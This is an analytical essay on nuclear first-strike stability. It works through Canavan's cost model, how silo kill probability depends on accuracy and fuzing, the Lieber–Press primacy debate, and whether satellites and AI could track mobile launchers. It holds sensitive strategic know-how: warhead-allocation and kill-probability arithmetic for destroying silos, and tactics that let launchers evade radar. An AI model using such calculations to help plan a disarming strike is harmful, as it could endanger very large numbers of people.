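The letters $F$ and $S$ now stand for numbers of warheads rather than costs, and a prime marks the enemy's quantities. $F$ is the number of warheads the first striker aims at value targets, and $S'$ is the number with which the enemy retaliates. The constant $k$ is one divided by the number of value targets, so with 1,000 targets, 1,000 warheads destroy about 63 per cent of the value. $L$ is the weight a state puts on damaging the enemy, like Kent's $\lambda$, and dividing by $1+L$ keeps the cost between 0 and 1. The cost of being struck first swaps the roles:

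$$C_2 = \frac{1 - e^{-kF'} + L\,e^{-k'S}}{1+L}.$$

Canavan's value targets are airfields, ports and what a country would need to recover after a strike. Kent assigned peace a lower cost than any nuclear war, but Canavan assigns it a cost of $L/(1+L)$ for the damage a state has not done to its enemy. With his usual $L$ of 0.6, this cost is 0.38, so a state will attack even without any fear of being attacked if $C_1$ falls below 0.38.

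He used these costs in a game between two equal forces. Each has 500 vulnerable missiles and 250 survivable ones with two warheads apiece, and the kill probability is 0.8. Both sides then add warheads to their vulnerable missiles. This raises $C_2$. It also lowers $C_1$, because an attacker has more warheads to destroy the enemy's missiles.

One side, chosen at random, gets the first opportunity to strike. If it declines, the opportunity passes to the other side. Up to about 3.5 warheads per vulnerable missile, neither side strikes. Above that ratio, whichever side has the opportunity strikes, because if it declined, the other side would strike.

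At five warheads per missile, $C_1$ is 0.33 and $C_2$ is 0.74. A side that enters a crisis with a chance $u$ of moving first can expect a cost of

$$0.33u + 0.74(1-u).$$

At even odds this is about 0.54, much more than the loss of 0.38 under peace, so both sides prefer to stay out of the crisis. A side gains by entering only if its chance of moving first is above 0.88. Since the other side's chance is $1-u$, neither gains while $u$ is between 0.12 and 0.88.

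The ratio $C_1/C_2$, by contrast, falls as soon as the sides have more than one warhead per missile. It reaches about 0.6 at three warheads per missile, where neither side has a reason to strike in the game. Canavan argues that nobody plans to strike second, so the gap between $C_1$ and the cost of peace is the better measure.

The stability in his game is fragile, however. The two sides avoid entering a crisis, but once they are in one, a side that learns it can move first attacks. The parameter $u$ can represent which side notices a crisis sooner or is better prepared for it. A state that believed its AI gave it a clear lead in warning and planning might put its own chance of moving first above 0.88, whether or not it was right.

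Canavan attributes his gloomier conclusions to Powell's assumption that any state would rather concede than fight a nuclear war, even one it started. Canavan thinks this assumption is reasonable for wars that destroy whole countries, but he argues that the losses from strikes limited to military targets could be smaller than what is at stake. He and Powell therefore disagree partly about whether a nuclear war could stay limited.

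When he applied the game to arms reductions from thousands of warheads on each side to 300, small forces were not clearly more stable than large ones. As arsenals shrank, the outcome of being struck first became less bad, while the outcome of striking first changed much less. The risk of being struck first therefore did less to discourage a crisis. But when he halved $L$ for both sides, the limits on $u$ practically disappeared.

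He then added a third power with 300 warheads to a rivalry between two powers with about 5,000 each. If a strong state struck the weak one first, it could expect fewer than 100 warheads in retaliation, a cost of about 0.1. Since that is below 0.38, it would attack to stop the small arsenal from growing. The weak state might then strike first, at a cost of about 0.9, because the cost of being struck would be higher. Canavan observes that no such attack has happened, which suggests that real states have less desire to damage each other than he assumed.

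### A worked example with two equal forces

Canavan's formulas let us compare the effects of better searching and better accuracy. The following calculation uses a hypothetical pair of countries.

Each side has 500 silo missiles with one warhead each and 250 hidden missiles with two each, for 1,000 warheads in all. The attacker fires one warhead at every silo and one at each hidden missile it has found. A warhead fired at a hidden missile always destroys it. The attacker aims its remaining warheads at value targets. There are 1,000 of these targets, so $k$ is 1/1000. The example sets $L$ to 0.6.

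Suppose first that the attacker finds no hidden missiles and that the kill probability against silos is 0.8. It spends 500 warheads to destroy 400. The victim retaliates with the 100 left in silos and the 500 on hidden missiles, while the attacker has 500 for value targets. So

$$C_1 = \frac{1 - e^{-0.6} + 0.6\,e^{-0.5}}{1.6} \approx 0.51, \qquad C_2 = \frac{1 - e^{-0.5} + 0.6\,e^{-0.6}}{1.6} \approx 0.45.$$

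The ratio is 1.13. Unlike Kent's index, this ratio can exceed 1, which happens when the attack uses more warheads than it destroys.

| Hidden missiles found | Kill probability against silos | Warheads in retaliation | Attacker's warheads for value targets | $C_1$ | $C_2$ | $C_1/C_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 600 | 500 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.13 |
| Half | 0.8 | 350 | 375 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.96 |
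| 90 per cent | 0.8 | 150 | 275 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| None | 0.95 | 525 | 500 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 1.03 |
| 90 per cent, but the victim launches half its silo missiles on warning | 0.8 | 350 | 275 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 1.13 |

Finding 90 per cent of the hidden missiles lowers the ratio much more than raising the kill probability to 0.95, because it removes 450 warheads from the retaliation rather than 75. Even perfect accuracy would lower the ratio only to 1.00, because half of the victim's warheads are not in silos. If AI mainly improves the search for hidden missiles, it would therefore change the quantity that affects the ratio more in this example.

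The result depends on the two sides' starting capabilities. If the kill probability were only 0.3, the ratio would be 1.44. Raising the kill probability to 0.8 would then lower the ratio by 0.31, almost as much as finding 90 per cent of the hidden missiles does.

The number of warheads per silo missile matters just as much. If each missile carries three warheads instead of one, the ratio is 0.65 even if no hidden missiles are found, because each warhead fired at a silo can destroy three. The American Minuteman III typically carries one warhead today but carried three in 1983 by Kent's count, and returning to three would need no new technology.

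By Canavan's preferred measure, the attacker has no reason to strike first until it can find nearly all the hidden missiles. When it finds half of them, the cost of striking first is 0.44, still above the 0.38 cost of peace. The cost of striking first falls just below the cost of peace when the attacker finds about 90 per cent. The ratio, by contrast, worsens steadily as the search improves.

### Choices hidden in the costs

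Nobody has measured $L$. Canavan (1997), in *Costs of Strikes Between Vulnerable Missile Forces*, concedes that adding the two kinds of damage has no firm basis, since they fall on different countries, but defends the sum as simple and plausible. He found that $L$ made little difference for a force of 1,000 three-warhead missiles. $L$ makes more difference in the example above, as does the damage scale $k$. The table gives $C_1/C_2$ with a kill probability of 0.8.

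| Assumption | No hidden missiles found | Half found | 90 per cent found |
|---|---|---|---|
| $L$ = 0.6, $k$ = 1/1000 | 1.13 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| $L$ = 0 (only one's own losses count) | 1.15 | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| $L$ = 1 (both kinds of damage count equally) | 1.12 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| $k$ = 1/100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Every ten warheads destroy half of what is left | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The ratio falls in every row but the last, so $L$ affects the size of the result more than its direction. But $L$, which represents how much each state is assumed to want to hurt the other, can change whether a cut in forces looks helpful. If both sides halve their forces and the attacker still finds 90 per cent of the hidden missiles, the ratio rises from 0.79 to 0.87 when $L$ is 0.6, but falls from 0.58 to 0.56 when $L$ is 0.

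With $L$ at 0.6 and 90 per cent found, about three-quarters of the cost of striking first comes from enemy targets left standing and a quarter from damage to the attacker's country. It is hard to believe that leaders would weigh the two that way after 150 nuclear explosions at home.

The last row of the table is the most serious challenge to the index. It uses the same steep damage rate as the earlier example of countries A and B. The ratio stays above 0.99 even if the attacker finds every hidden missile, because the 100 warheads left in silos would still destroy almost everything. Better searching makes a first strike more tempting only if leaders believe retaliation would spare most of what they care about, either because it would hit military targets or because very few weapons would survive.

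Podvig (2012), a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, goes further and calls the numbers used to judge deterrence "completely arbitrary". This criticism is fair for $L$ and for any single value of the index, but it is weaker for comparisons that hold across a wide range of assumptions, as most of these do.

The use of a ratio is also open to dispute. Canavan notes that analysts also use the difference between the two costs, or $C_2$ alone, which some Russian analyses prefer. In the example, $C_2$ rises only from 0.45 with no hidden missiles found to 0.47 with 90 per cent found, so an analyst who relied on it would conclude that the search had little effect.

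### Mistaken searches and hasty launches

The index assumes that an attacker knows how many hidden missiles it has found. Suppose its software identifies 225, but 100 of these targets are decoys or empty vehicles. The attacker fires 225 warheads and learns only afterward that it has destroyed 125 missiles. It then faces 350 warheads in retaliation instead of 150, and the cost of striking first is 0.47 instead of 0.37. Cautious leaders would allow for such errors, so they would find a real first strike less attractive than the index suggests. The index is calculated the same way for overconfident leaders, who would ignore this risk.

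In the last row of the worked example, the victim launches half its silo missiles on warning. The ratio returns to 1.13, its value when the attacker finds no hidden missiles. But this recovery depends partly on the attacker wasting warheads on empty silos. An attacker that expected the launch would do better to aim the 500 warheads meant for the silos at value targets instead. The cost of striking first would then be 0.44, still more than the original 0.37, but the cost of being struck would be 0.55, and the ratio would return to 0.79.

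A state that launches on warning might also launch because of a false alarm. The index has no term for this risk. Every missile that escapes counts fully toward the score, and would count the same if the warning system were wrong once a year. A state that used the index to design its forces could therefore improve its score in a way that makes accidental war more likely.

The index also doesn't allow for doubt about whether such a launch would work. Davis noted that leaders might not have enough time to receive warning and decide. He feared that a military expecting to lose its missiles before it can fire them could come to treat its plans for prompt retaliation as a reason to strike first.

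## Missile accuracy and the survival of silos

In the example of two equal forces, raising the kill probability against silos from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the temptation to strike first almost as much as finding 90 per cent of the hidden missiles did. The kill probability of American submarine warheads against silos has risen by even more since the 1980s. Lieber and Press (2006) argued in *The End of MAD?* that the United States could conceivably destroy all of Russia's or China's long-range nuclear weapons in a first strike. Their critics generally don't dispute the gains in accuracy, but doubt that any leader could count on an attack that has to succeed everywhere at once.

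### From accuracy to kill probability

A nuclear explosion destroys a silo mainly through blast pressure. Near the explosion this falls with the cube of the distance, so at twice the distance it is about one-eighth as strong. Each pairing of warhead and silo therefore has a lethal radius ($LR$), within which the explosion destroys the silo. If warheads scatter evenly around the aim point, the kill probability is

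$$p = 1 - 0.5^{(LR/CEP)^2}.$$

When $LR$ equals the CEP, half the warheads land close enough and $p$ is 0.5. Halving the CEP raises the exponent from 1 to 4, and $p$ rises to 0.94. (The formula treats the lethal radius as a sharp edge, though real damage tapers off with distance.)

Changing a warhead's explosive yield has much less effect than changing the missile's accuracy. *Intercontinental Ballistic Missiles and Their Role in Future Nuclear Forces*, a Johns Hopkins study (Evans and Schwalbe, 2017), notes that the lethal radius grows only with the cube root of the yield. It shrinks with the cube root of the silo's hardness, the pressure the silo can withstand. Halving the CEP therefore helps the attacker as much as making the warhead eight times more powerful.

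The same cube root limits what the defender can gain by hardening silos. Doubling a silo's hardness shortens the lethal radius by about a fifth. This lowers the kill probability from 0.50 to 0.35 if $LR$ was originally equal to the CEP, but only from 0.998 to 0.98 if $LR$ was originally three times the CEP. According to Evans and Schwalbe, further hardening is worth little once the CEP falls to about 150 feet (46 metres), for warheads of hundreds of kilotons.

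A warhead must also arrive and explode. If it does so with probability $r$, its chance of destroying the silo is $rp$. With $n$ warheads that fail independently, the chance that at least one destroys the silo is $1-(1-rp)^n$. The table uses an illustrative reliability of 85 per cent.

| $LR$ divided by CEP | One warhead, always works | One warhead, 85% reliable | Two warheads, each 85% reliable |
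|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| 3 | 0.998 | 0.85 | 0.98 |

Once $LR$ is twice the CEP, most of the remaining failures come from missiles breaking down, so a second warhead helps much more than better accuracy.

In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council calculated that a 335-kiloton warhead had a 66 per cent chance of severely damaging a Russian silo from about 1966, but only a 39 per cent chance against one from about 1975 (Rodriguez, 2019, *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike?*). If the CEP was the same in both cases, the formula implies that the newer silo was about three times as hard. Two warheads had a 63 per cent chance against the newer silo, and three had a 77 per cent chance.

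### The 2006 attack on Russia

Lieber and Press chose Russia because it had the largest arsenal after the American one, making it the hardest case for their claim. They used the same kind of exchange model that Cold War analysts had used to show that a disarming strike was impossible. Their simulated attack sent 2,890 weapons against 799 targets, and the calculations suggested that Russia would probably lose its entire long-range force. They expected an attack to fail if Russia was on alert.

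In *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* by Lantis, Sauer and colleagues (2007), an exchange of letters about the article, James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School objected that the assumptions in the article's model determined its result. The model assumed that Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers were on a few runways, its mobile missiles were in garrison, and its leaders had no time to launch. Wirtz pointed out that if Russia had the same advantages, the model would show Russian primacy, with only the American submarines at sea surviving.

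Podvig (2006), in *Speaking of nuclear primacy*, disputed the factual basis as well. Some evidence suggested that Russia's peacetime practice allowed up to a quarter of its mobile missiles to be in the field, and he thought it a stretch to assume none were. He also thought a real attack would follow a period of tension, during which Russia could disperse its forces.

Lieber and Press replied in the comments under his post that their claim about mobile missiles rested on interviews with a few experts, who believed that at times no mobile missiles were on patrol. They agreed that an attack without a preceding crisis was very unlikely. But they worried about a crisis, especially one with China, whose leaders would feel pressure to disperse or fuel their missiles and might seem to be preparing an attack.

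This moves their argument far from a disarming strike on Russia and makes it more plausible, since the argument now requires only that a state fear for its weapons. Most of the dispute was about where Russia's submarines and vehicles would be, and the case against silos does not depend on that.

### From 9 per cent to 90

Lieber and Press returned to accuracy in a 2017 article, where they also argued that better sensors were exposing mobile forces. Their Belfer Center summary, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, estimates that an American submarine warhead had about a 9 per cent chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90 per cent chance in 2017. They attribute the increase to better missile guidance and better knowledge of the submarine's position at launch.

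If accuracy alone explains the rise, the formula implies that the CEP shrank to about a fifth of its earlier value. Without better accuracy, the warhead would have needed about 120 times the yield to produce the same rise.

The full article also compared land-based missiles. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, reports that about a quarter of the land-based warheads of 1985, and nearly all the submarine warheads, would have exploded too far from a silo to destroy it. For 2017, Lieber and Press expected some missiles to break down but none to miss. Elsewhere in the article, in a passage that Rodriguez quotes, they expected 20 to 30 per cent of modern missiles to miss or fail. The implied success rate of 70 to 80 per cent is more cautious than the 90 per cent in the summary, and the difference matters when an attacker has hundreds of silos to destroy.

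They also argued that accurate warheads can be smaller and can explode high enough above the ground to avoid most radioactive fallout, so a first strike would kill far fewer civilians. The attack on Russia that they modeled in 2006 would not have kept casualties that low. Wirtz, working from an older study of a larger attack, thought it would kill or injure about 25 million people.

### A better-timed explosion

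Part of the improvement came from the fuze, the device that controls when a warhead explodes. The older fuze on the W76, the most common American submarine warhead, detonated it at a height fixed before launch. The new one adjusts the height during the descent, so some warheads that would have exploded just too far from a silo now explode close enough to destroy it. The effect resembles a smaller CEP, although the missile's guidance is unchanged.

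*Warhead "Super-Fuze" Increases Targeting Capability Of US SSBN Force* (Kristensen, 2017) summarizes an analysis by Kristensen, Matthew McKinzie and Theodore Postol. They estimated that all American submarine warheads could now destroy hardened targets, up from about 20 per cent a decade earlier. In a passage reproduced in the Institute for Public Accuracy's *U.S. Breakthrough on Nuclear First Strike Threatens Stability*, they estimated that the killing power of the whole American missile force had roughly tripled. Lieber and Press estimated a smaller increase, a rough doubling for the submarine fleet, according to an investigation by the Center for Public Integrity.

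The US nuclear weapons agency denies that the fuze provides any new military capability. Physics Today's *Did a warhead's refurbishment enhance its military capabilities?* (2017) sets this denial beside the Pentagon's budget documents for 2016, which credited the fuze with adding "an efficient hard target kill capability". The two are hard to reconcile unless the agency means only that some other American warhead could already destroy hard targets.

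Kristensen and his co-authors expect other states to see missile submarines increasingly as first-strike weapons, though strategists have usually thought of them as a force held for retaliation. James Acton told the Center for Public Integrity that fear of a first strike could give Russia or China a reason to use nuclear weapons first in a crisis. Jon Wolfsthal, a former White House adviser, described a benefit of better warheads, which he said had helped persuade American military leaders that they could manage with a third fewer.

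### The last few silos

For most of the missile age, an attacker could not easily make up for poor accuracy by sending several warheads to each silo. If the first exploded without destroying the silo, its blast and debris could destroy or deflect the next, a problem known as fratricide. Lieber and Press think better accuracy has solved this problem. They argue that if the first warhead explodes, it now destroys the silo, so it no longer matters what happens to the second. If the first fails on the way, there is usually no explosion to interfere with the second. The argument is persuasive for two warheads aimed at one silo, but less so for a field of silos, where an explosion at one might disturb a warhead on its way to another.

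Doubts about reliability are harder to dismiss, because engineers can test missiles one at a time but nobody has ever tested a launch of hundreds against a defended country. The formula for several warheads also assumes that they fail independently, which isn't true if they share a flaw. During production of the new fuze, a five-dollar capacitor performed poorly in tests, and the manufacturer had to replace it in hundreds of units, according to the Center for Public Integrity. An attacker has to worry that the tests missed another flaw.

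Suppose an attacker aims at 200 silos and each warhead has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target.

| Warheads per silo | Total warheads | Expected surviving silos | Chance that none survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 40 | almost 0 |
| 2 | 400 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 3 | 600 | 1.6 | 20% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.3 | 73% |

With three warheads per silo, the attacker can expect to destroy more than 99 per cent of the silos but will still probably face retaliation. With four, the chance that no silo survives is 73 per cent. A one-in-ten chance that all the warheads share a disabling flaw lowers that figure to about 65 per cent, and no number of extra warheads can then raise it above 90 per cent.

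How much accuracy matters depends on what the attacker is trying to achieve. Wirtz thinks even a remote possibility of retaliation would deter all but the most reckless leaders, and Podvig thinks a mere chance of some weapons getting through is enough. Both are probably right about a leader choosing between an attack and ordinary peace. But to a leader who already expects to be attacked, destroying 192 of 200 missiles may look worthwhile. Accuracy therefore adds more to the danger of an existing crisis than to the temptation to start one.

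The 2006 model, Rodriguez's estimates and the Johns Hopkins study also leave out launch on warning, which could empty many of the silos before the warheads land.

### Later estimates

Published simulations suggest that extra warheads help even less than the independence formula predicts. In War on the Rocks' *Launch Under Attack*, a simulated Russian attack with one warhead per silo left about 205 of 400 American silo missiles intact. An attack with every available Russian ballistic missile, which put three or four warheads on each silo, left about 102. If each extra warhead had been as effective as the first, only about 40 would have survived. A likely reason for the difference is that Russia would use its best warheads first and less accurate ones later. The simulation did not include fratricide, so it may still overestimate how many missiles the attack would destroy.

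The Natural Resources Defense Council found a similar result for an American attack on Russia. In its model, 720 American warheads severely damaged all but 24 of Russia's 360 silos, and another 360 warheads severely damaged only seven more. The silos that survive two warheads are probably the hardest ones, so a third warhead is less effective against them than its average performance would suggest.

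Rodriguez combined such results with her own judgement to estimate how much of each country's whole arsenal would survive a first strike. She expected 990 to 1,500 deployed American warheads to survive a Russian strike, and 450 to 1,240 Russian warheads to survive an American one. She thought the American strike would destroy 75 to 99 per cent of Russia's silo missiles. Her lowest and highest Russian totals differ by nearly 800 warheads. Uncertainty about silos accounts for only about 100 of these, and uncertainty about submarines for about 390.

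She generously assumes that 60 to 100 per cent of Russia's bomber weapons would survive, whereas Podvig writes that no Soviet or Russian planner ever counted on bombers surviving an attack. Without the bombers, her estimate of Russia's surviving warheads drops to roughly 170 to 770. Even 170 warheads would be a catastrophe for the United States, so her main conclusion holds.

Evans and Schwalbe asked whether the United States should keep silo missiles after the current ones wear out. In one of their calculations, an attacker has 200 warheads with a 75 per cent kill probability and 600 with a 20 per cent kill probability. One or two silos survive if the defender has 100, and 530 survive if it has 800. By the same arithmetic, about 150 of 400 would survive, so halving the number of silos from 800 would reduce the number of survivors by nearly three-quarters.

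They also calculated how many warheads an attacker must use to leave no more than 20 silos standing, if each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target. The attacker needs about 150 warheads against 100 silos and about 2,500 against 800. Silos that cannot survive a large attack can therefore still protect a country by using up the enemy's arsenal. Silos are also safe from a small nuclear power that can use only 50 to 100 warheads, which would do better to attack bomber and submarine bases.

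The study assumed that Russia and the United States would keep to the New START limits after the treaty expired, as it now has. If Russia loads more warheads onto its missiles, it can more easily spare the warheads needed to attack American silos.

### What AI could add

Most of the gain in accuracy came from guidance, navigation and fuzing, and the United States had much of it before modern AI existed. Planners were already discussing the improved W76 fuze in 1997. The best American warheads have little left to gain from better accuracy, because breakdowns now cause most of their failures.

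States with less accurate missiles have more room to improve. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the blogger pimpale expects AI-assisted research to make missile guidance more precise. This forecast is reasonable, since AI already does a good deal of engineering work. In *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict*, Lieber and Press (2016) say that the technologies behind the American gains are widely available and within reach of Russia, China and Pakistan. Faster progress would also shorten the useful life of harder silos, which Evans and Schwalbe would build only if enemies were likely to need many years to reduce their missiles' miss distance below 150 feet.

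AI might help more by identifying the silos that survive when missiles fail. An attacker that could see which silos had survived would not need to send two warheads to each. In the example with 200 silos, it could fire 200 warheads, find the 40 survivors and fire 40 more. It would expect eight silos to survive, the same as if it had fired 400 at once. A third round of eight would bring the expected number below two, using 248 warheads in total instead of the 600 needed to send three to each silo at once.

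The second wave may arrive too late, because a land-based missile takes roughly half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, and the owner of the 40 surviving missiles could fire them in that time. Dust and smoke would also make damage hard to judge from above. If software wrongly marked four of the 40 survivors as destroyed, about 11 silos would remain after the second wave instead of eight. Replacing a missile that fails at launch is easier because the attacker knows about the failure at once. But this mostly requires good communications and a prepared plan, and conventional software could handle much of the planning.

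There is little public evidence that AI has improved either task in a nuclear force. Lieber and Press's 2017 summary mentions AI only in a list of technologies that add to the effects of better accuracy and sensing, and does not estimate how much AI contributes.

Conventional weapons could change the problem more, because leaders might be more willing to use them. Ludvik notes that governments that considered attacking a rival's nuclear arsenal in past crises strongly preferred conventional weapons, and he believes these can now destroy even silos. Lieber and Press are more doubtful. The most powerful American conventional bomb explodes with the force of 3 to 5 tons of TNT, compared with about 300 tons for the smallest American nuclear weapon. By the cube-root rule, its lethal radius would be about a quarter as large, so it would need to be about four times as accurate to be as effective.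 In practice it has to hit the silo directly, and jamming, air defences or bad weather can prevent that.

Software that recognizes a target from a camera image could help a weapon hit a silo when an enemy jams satellite navigation. It could not make a bomber or cruise missile arrive as fast as a ballistic missile, and a slow attack on hundreds of silos gives the defender hours to notice it.

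## Finding mobile launchers from space

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to detect an object, identify it as a launcher and not a petrol tanker, track it while it drives and hides, and deliver a weapon before it leaves. If each task succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the attacker destroys about 66 out of 100 launchers.

Tracking a whole force of mobile launchers is much harder than detecting one vehicle. Mainly for this reason, most published calculations are less encouraging for the attacker than the accounts of some writers, who think technology has nearly solved the problem. The Cipher Brief's *The Future of Intelligence Space Assets* describes radar, cameras and AI as parts of one system that can provide "constant almost real-time global surveillance". *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020), from the American think tank FPRI, finds that the United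 States and others are increasingly able to attack mobile nuclear forces.

### How far a launcher can drive

If a launcher drives at speed $v$ and the attacker last saw it a time $t$ ago, it is somewhere in a circle with area

$$A = \pi (vt)^2.$$

A launcher moving at 40 km/h could be anywhere within an area of about 310 square kilometres after 15 minutes and about 5,000 after an hour. Roads reduce the area to search. On a single road with no turnings, the launcher can only be ahead of or behind its last known position, so the length of road to search grows in proportion to time rather than to the square of time.

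Li (2007), in *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, calculated how many warheads the United States would need to destroy one DF-31, then China's new road-mobile missile, if it knew where the launcher was when the attack began. Li assumed that a submarine-launched missile arrives in 14 minutes, that the launcher drives the whole time, and that a 100-kiloton warhead destroys it from up to 2.9 kilometres away. At China's average road density, the attack takes two warheads if the launcher drives at 20 km/h, eight at 40 km/h and 40 at 90 km/h. A very dense road network doubles these numbers.

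Li expected China to deploy about 20 such launchers. Even at 80 warheads each, the attack would have needed 1,600, and the United States then had 1,632 warheads of that type on its submarines. He concluded that the launchers could not survive just by driving and would have to hide. China is now in a better position. Attacking its 132 long-range launchers with eight warheads each would take 1,056 warheads, more than the United States has deployed on submarines.

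Li's figure of 14 minutes covers only the missile's flight. The table adds a delay between the last sighting and the missile's launch, and otherwise keeps his assumptions for a launcher moving at 40 km/h.

| Minutes from sighting to launch | Minutes from sighting to arrival | Uncertainty area (sq km) | Warheads needed per launcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | 270 | 8 |
| 5 | 19 | 500 | 15 |
| 10 | 24 | 800 | 24 |
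| 30 | 44 | 2,700 | 80 |
| 60 | 74 | 7,600 | 226 |

AI can shorten the delay in the first column. After a satellite takes a picture, somebody has to find the launcher in it, check the identification, assign a weapon and obtain an order to fire. Software that cut this delay from 30 minutes to five would reduce the warheads needed from 80 to 15. Cutting the last five minutes would reduce the number by only seven more, and a leader would spend some of that time deciding whether to start a nuclear war.

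Faster image processing does not shorten the wait for a satellite to pass. If one passes every 30 minutes and leaders decide to attack at a random moment, the latest picture is 15 minutes old on average, even if software reads it instantly. The launcher can also move during the missile's flight, so the attacker needs about 35 warheads per launcher.

Finding a mobile launcher from space does not shorten the attacking missile's flight, and the launcher can move before the missile arrives. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, put the flight time of long-range ballistic missiles at 20 to 40 minutes, and note that cruise missiles would take hours to reach targets deep inside Russia or China. An attacker could address this by sending the launcher's new position to the missile in flight. The United States has not equipped its nuclear missiles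 to receive such messages, because an enemy might block them or divert the warhead. Today's ballistic warheads also cannot steer once the missile has released them, about ten minutes after launch.

### What radar can detect

Ordinary satellite cameras need daylight and fairly clear skies, which they have over land about 30 per cent of the time. An attack on a whole force needs these conditions in many places at once. Fetter and Sankaran checked a year of hourly weather data for two American submarine bases and two bomber bases, and found that cameras could have seen all four at the same time less than 1 per cent of the time.

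Radar works at night and through cloud. In one mode, a satellite combines echoes collected along its path into a detailed picture, which works best for stationary objects. In another, it detects moving vehicles by the small change in frequency they cause in the echo. This second mode misses launchers that have stopped or are driving across the radar's line of sight, because only movement towards or away from the satellite changes the frequency.

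In the 2000s, the US Air Force and intelligence agencies planned a constellation called Space Radar that would use both modes. The Congressional Budget Office's *Alternatives for Military Space Radar* (2007) compared four designs with five to 21 satellites. They would have cost from about $25 billion to more than $90 billion over 20 years. On average, the smallest constellation would have taken about 45 minutes to produce a picture on request, and the largest less than seven minutes.

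The Congressional Budget Office still judged all four "impractical for tracking" individual vehicles, because none could watch an area without long gaps. According to Fetter and Sankaran's account of the study, the 21-satellite system could have photographed a given place 20 to 40 per cent of the time and, on the most optimistic assumptions, observed fairly fast vehicles 40 to 67 per cent of the time.

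Slow vehicles are also hard to detect because the radar must distinguish their motion from that of the ground, which moves at about 24,000 km/h relative to the satellite. The Congressional Budget Office expected the smaller of the two radars it considered to detect vehicles slower than about 32 km/h only if its signal processing came close to the theoretical best. That may have been too pessimistic, since Canada's RADARSAT-2 satellite later detected cars moving at 8 km/h in a demonstration.

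Li assumed the radar would meet the programme's goals, including a minimum detectable speed of 2.4 km/h, and examined how a Chinese crew could evade it. In his scenario, the launcher drives at 20 km/h on ordinary roads in weather that blocks cameras. Three-storey buildings close to the road hide it from any satellite lower than 51 degrees above the horizon, and the radar's moving-target mode does not work within 20 degrees of straight overhead. The radar therefore has less than a one-in-four chance of detecting the launcher. Hills give similar protection, and trees on both sides of the road hide the launcher almost completely.

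Turning also helps a launcher evade the radar, because at some point in almost every bend it moves across the line of sight and disappears. On a straight road that runs across the line of sight, it can stay invisible for 36 to 100 seconds and travel up to 560 metres. The radar would pick it up again on an empty road, but at a busy junction the radar might follow the wrong truck.

Of the obstacles Li describes, the most expensive for the attacker is a flat-sided metal cover over the launcher that reflects radar waves away from the satellite. The weaker the echo, the closer the satellite must be, so the same coverage takes more satellites. The programme's figure of 21 satellites is based on a launcher that reflects as much as a 10-square-metre target. If a cover cuts that to 2 square metres, the system needs 50 satellites. It needs 200 at 0.2 square metres and 2,139 at the theoretical minimum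 of 0.01. A real cover would reflect more than the minimum, and Li concedes that the front of the truck would be hard to shield.

More satellites would also weaken some of these tricks, because several could view the same road from different angles. If each satellite has a 25 per cent chance of a clear view, and the chances are independent, a single satellite misses the launcher 75 per cent of the time, but ten all miss it only 6 per cent of the time. Buildings on one side of a road give little protection against views from that many angles, though a thick tree canopy still blocks all ten satellites.

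### Covering roads and tracking a force

The best-known calculation on the other side comes from the 2017 article by Lieber and Press, which Loss (2019) summarizes in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?* Their example, North Korea, favours the attacker because the country is about one-eightieth the size of China. Lieber and Press calculated that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 per cent of North Korea's roads on as many as 50 passes a day. Four drones flying outside the country and four inside its airspace could watch about 97 per cent of the roads continuously. They added that the United States would have ground sensors, hacked communications and other satellites.

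Fifty satellite passes a day leave gaps of about 29 minutes, in which a launcher moving at 40 km/h can travel 19 kilometres. Because satellites follow predictable orbits, a crew can leave one tunnel after a pass and reach another tunnel before the next pass. The Stanton Foundation's *2021 Nuclear Security Grant Proposal Example* (2021) argues that regular gaps like this can defeat tracking altogether. Each time a launcher moves unseen, the number of places where it might be grows, and watching the roads afterwards doesn't reduce that number while the launcher stays hidden.

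The drones matter most in the North Korean case because they could fill the gaps in satellite coverage. Four of them would have to keep flying over a country at war, or nearly at war, with the United States. Russia and China have much better air defences and far more territory, so an attacker would have to rely mainly on satellites against them.

The proposal published by the Stanton Foundation also criticizes the habit of asking whether a sensor can follow a single launcher. An attacker wants to destroy the whole force at nearly the same moment. Some launchers will be in tunnels when it decides to strike, so it must already have tracked them there over days or weeks. Suppose each launcher moves once a day and the attacker follows 95 per cent of the moves. After two weeks it will still know where about half the launchers are, or more if it finds some of the lost ones again.

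MacDonald's 2021 MIT doctoral thesis, *Hide and Seek*, combined these pieces in one set of models. He designed satellite constellations and ran many randomized simulations to see how often each would detect launchers. A second model kept track of the area where each launcher might be, and a third covered that area with circles, each showing where one warhead would destroy a launcher. He then simulated attacks on a rival with forces similar to the attacker's and on a weaker one, and worked backwards to the number of satellites needed to track launchers well enough.

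Finding mobile launchers from space was estimated to require 50 or more radar satellites, depending on conditions, at a total cost of a few hundred billion dollars. Even then, the system was vulnerable to countermeasures that were cheap or that states already had. MacDonald (2023), in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space*, argued that earlier research had implicitly assumed that states would operate their mobile missiles badly. He found that the missiles can easily survive today if crews make simple changes in how they operate, and that technical countermeasures could protect them into the near future.

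This is a strong argument about what a competent defender can do, but it is weaker as a prediction because real crews may lack up-to-date data on satellite orbits, enough tunnels or enough practice. The defender also has to know which sensors it is hiding from. A crew that times its drive to avoid every known satellite may still pass an unknown ground sensor or a stealthy drone.

### What cheaper satellites change

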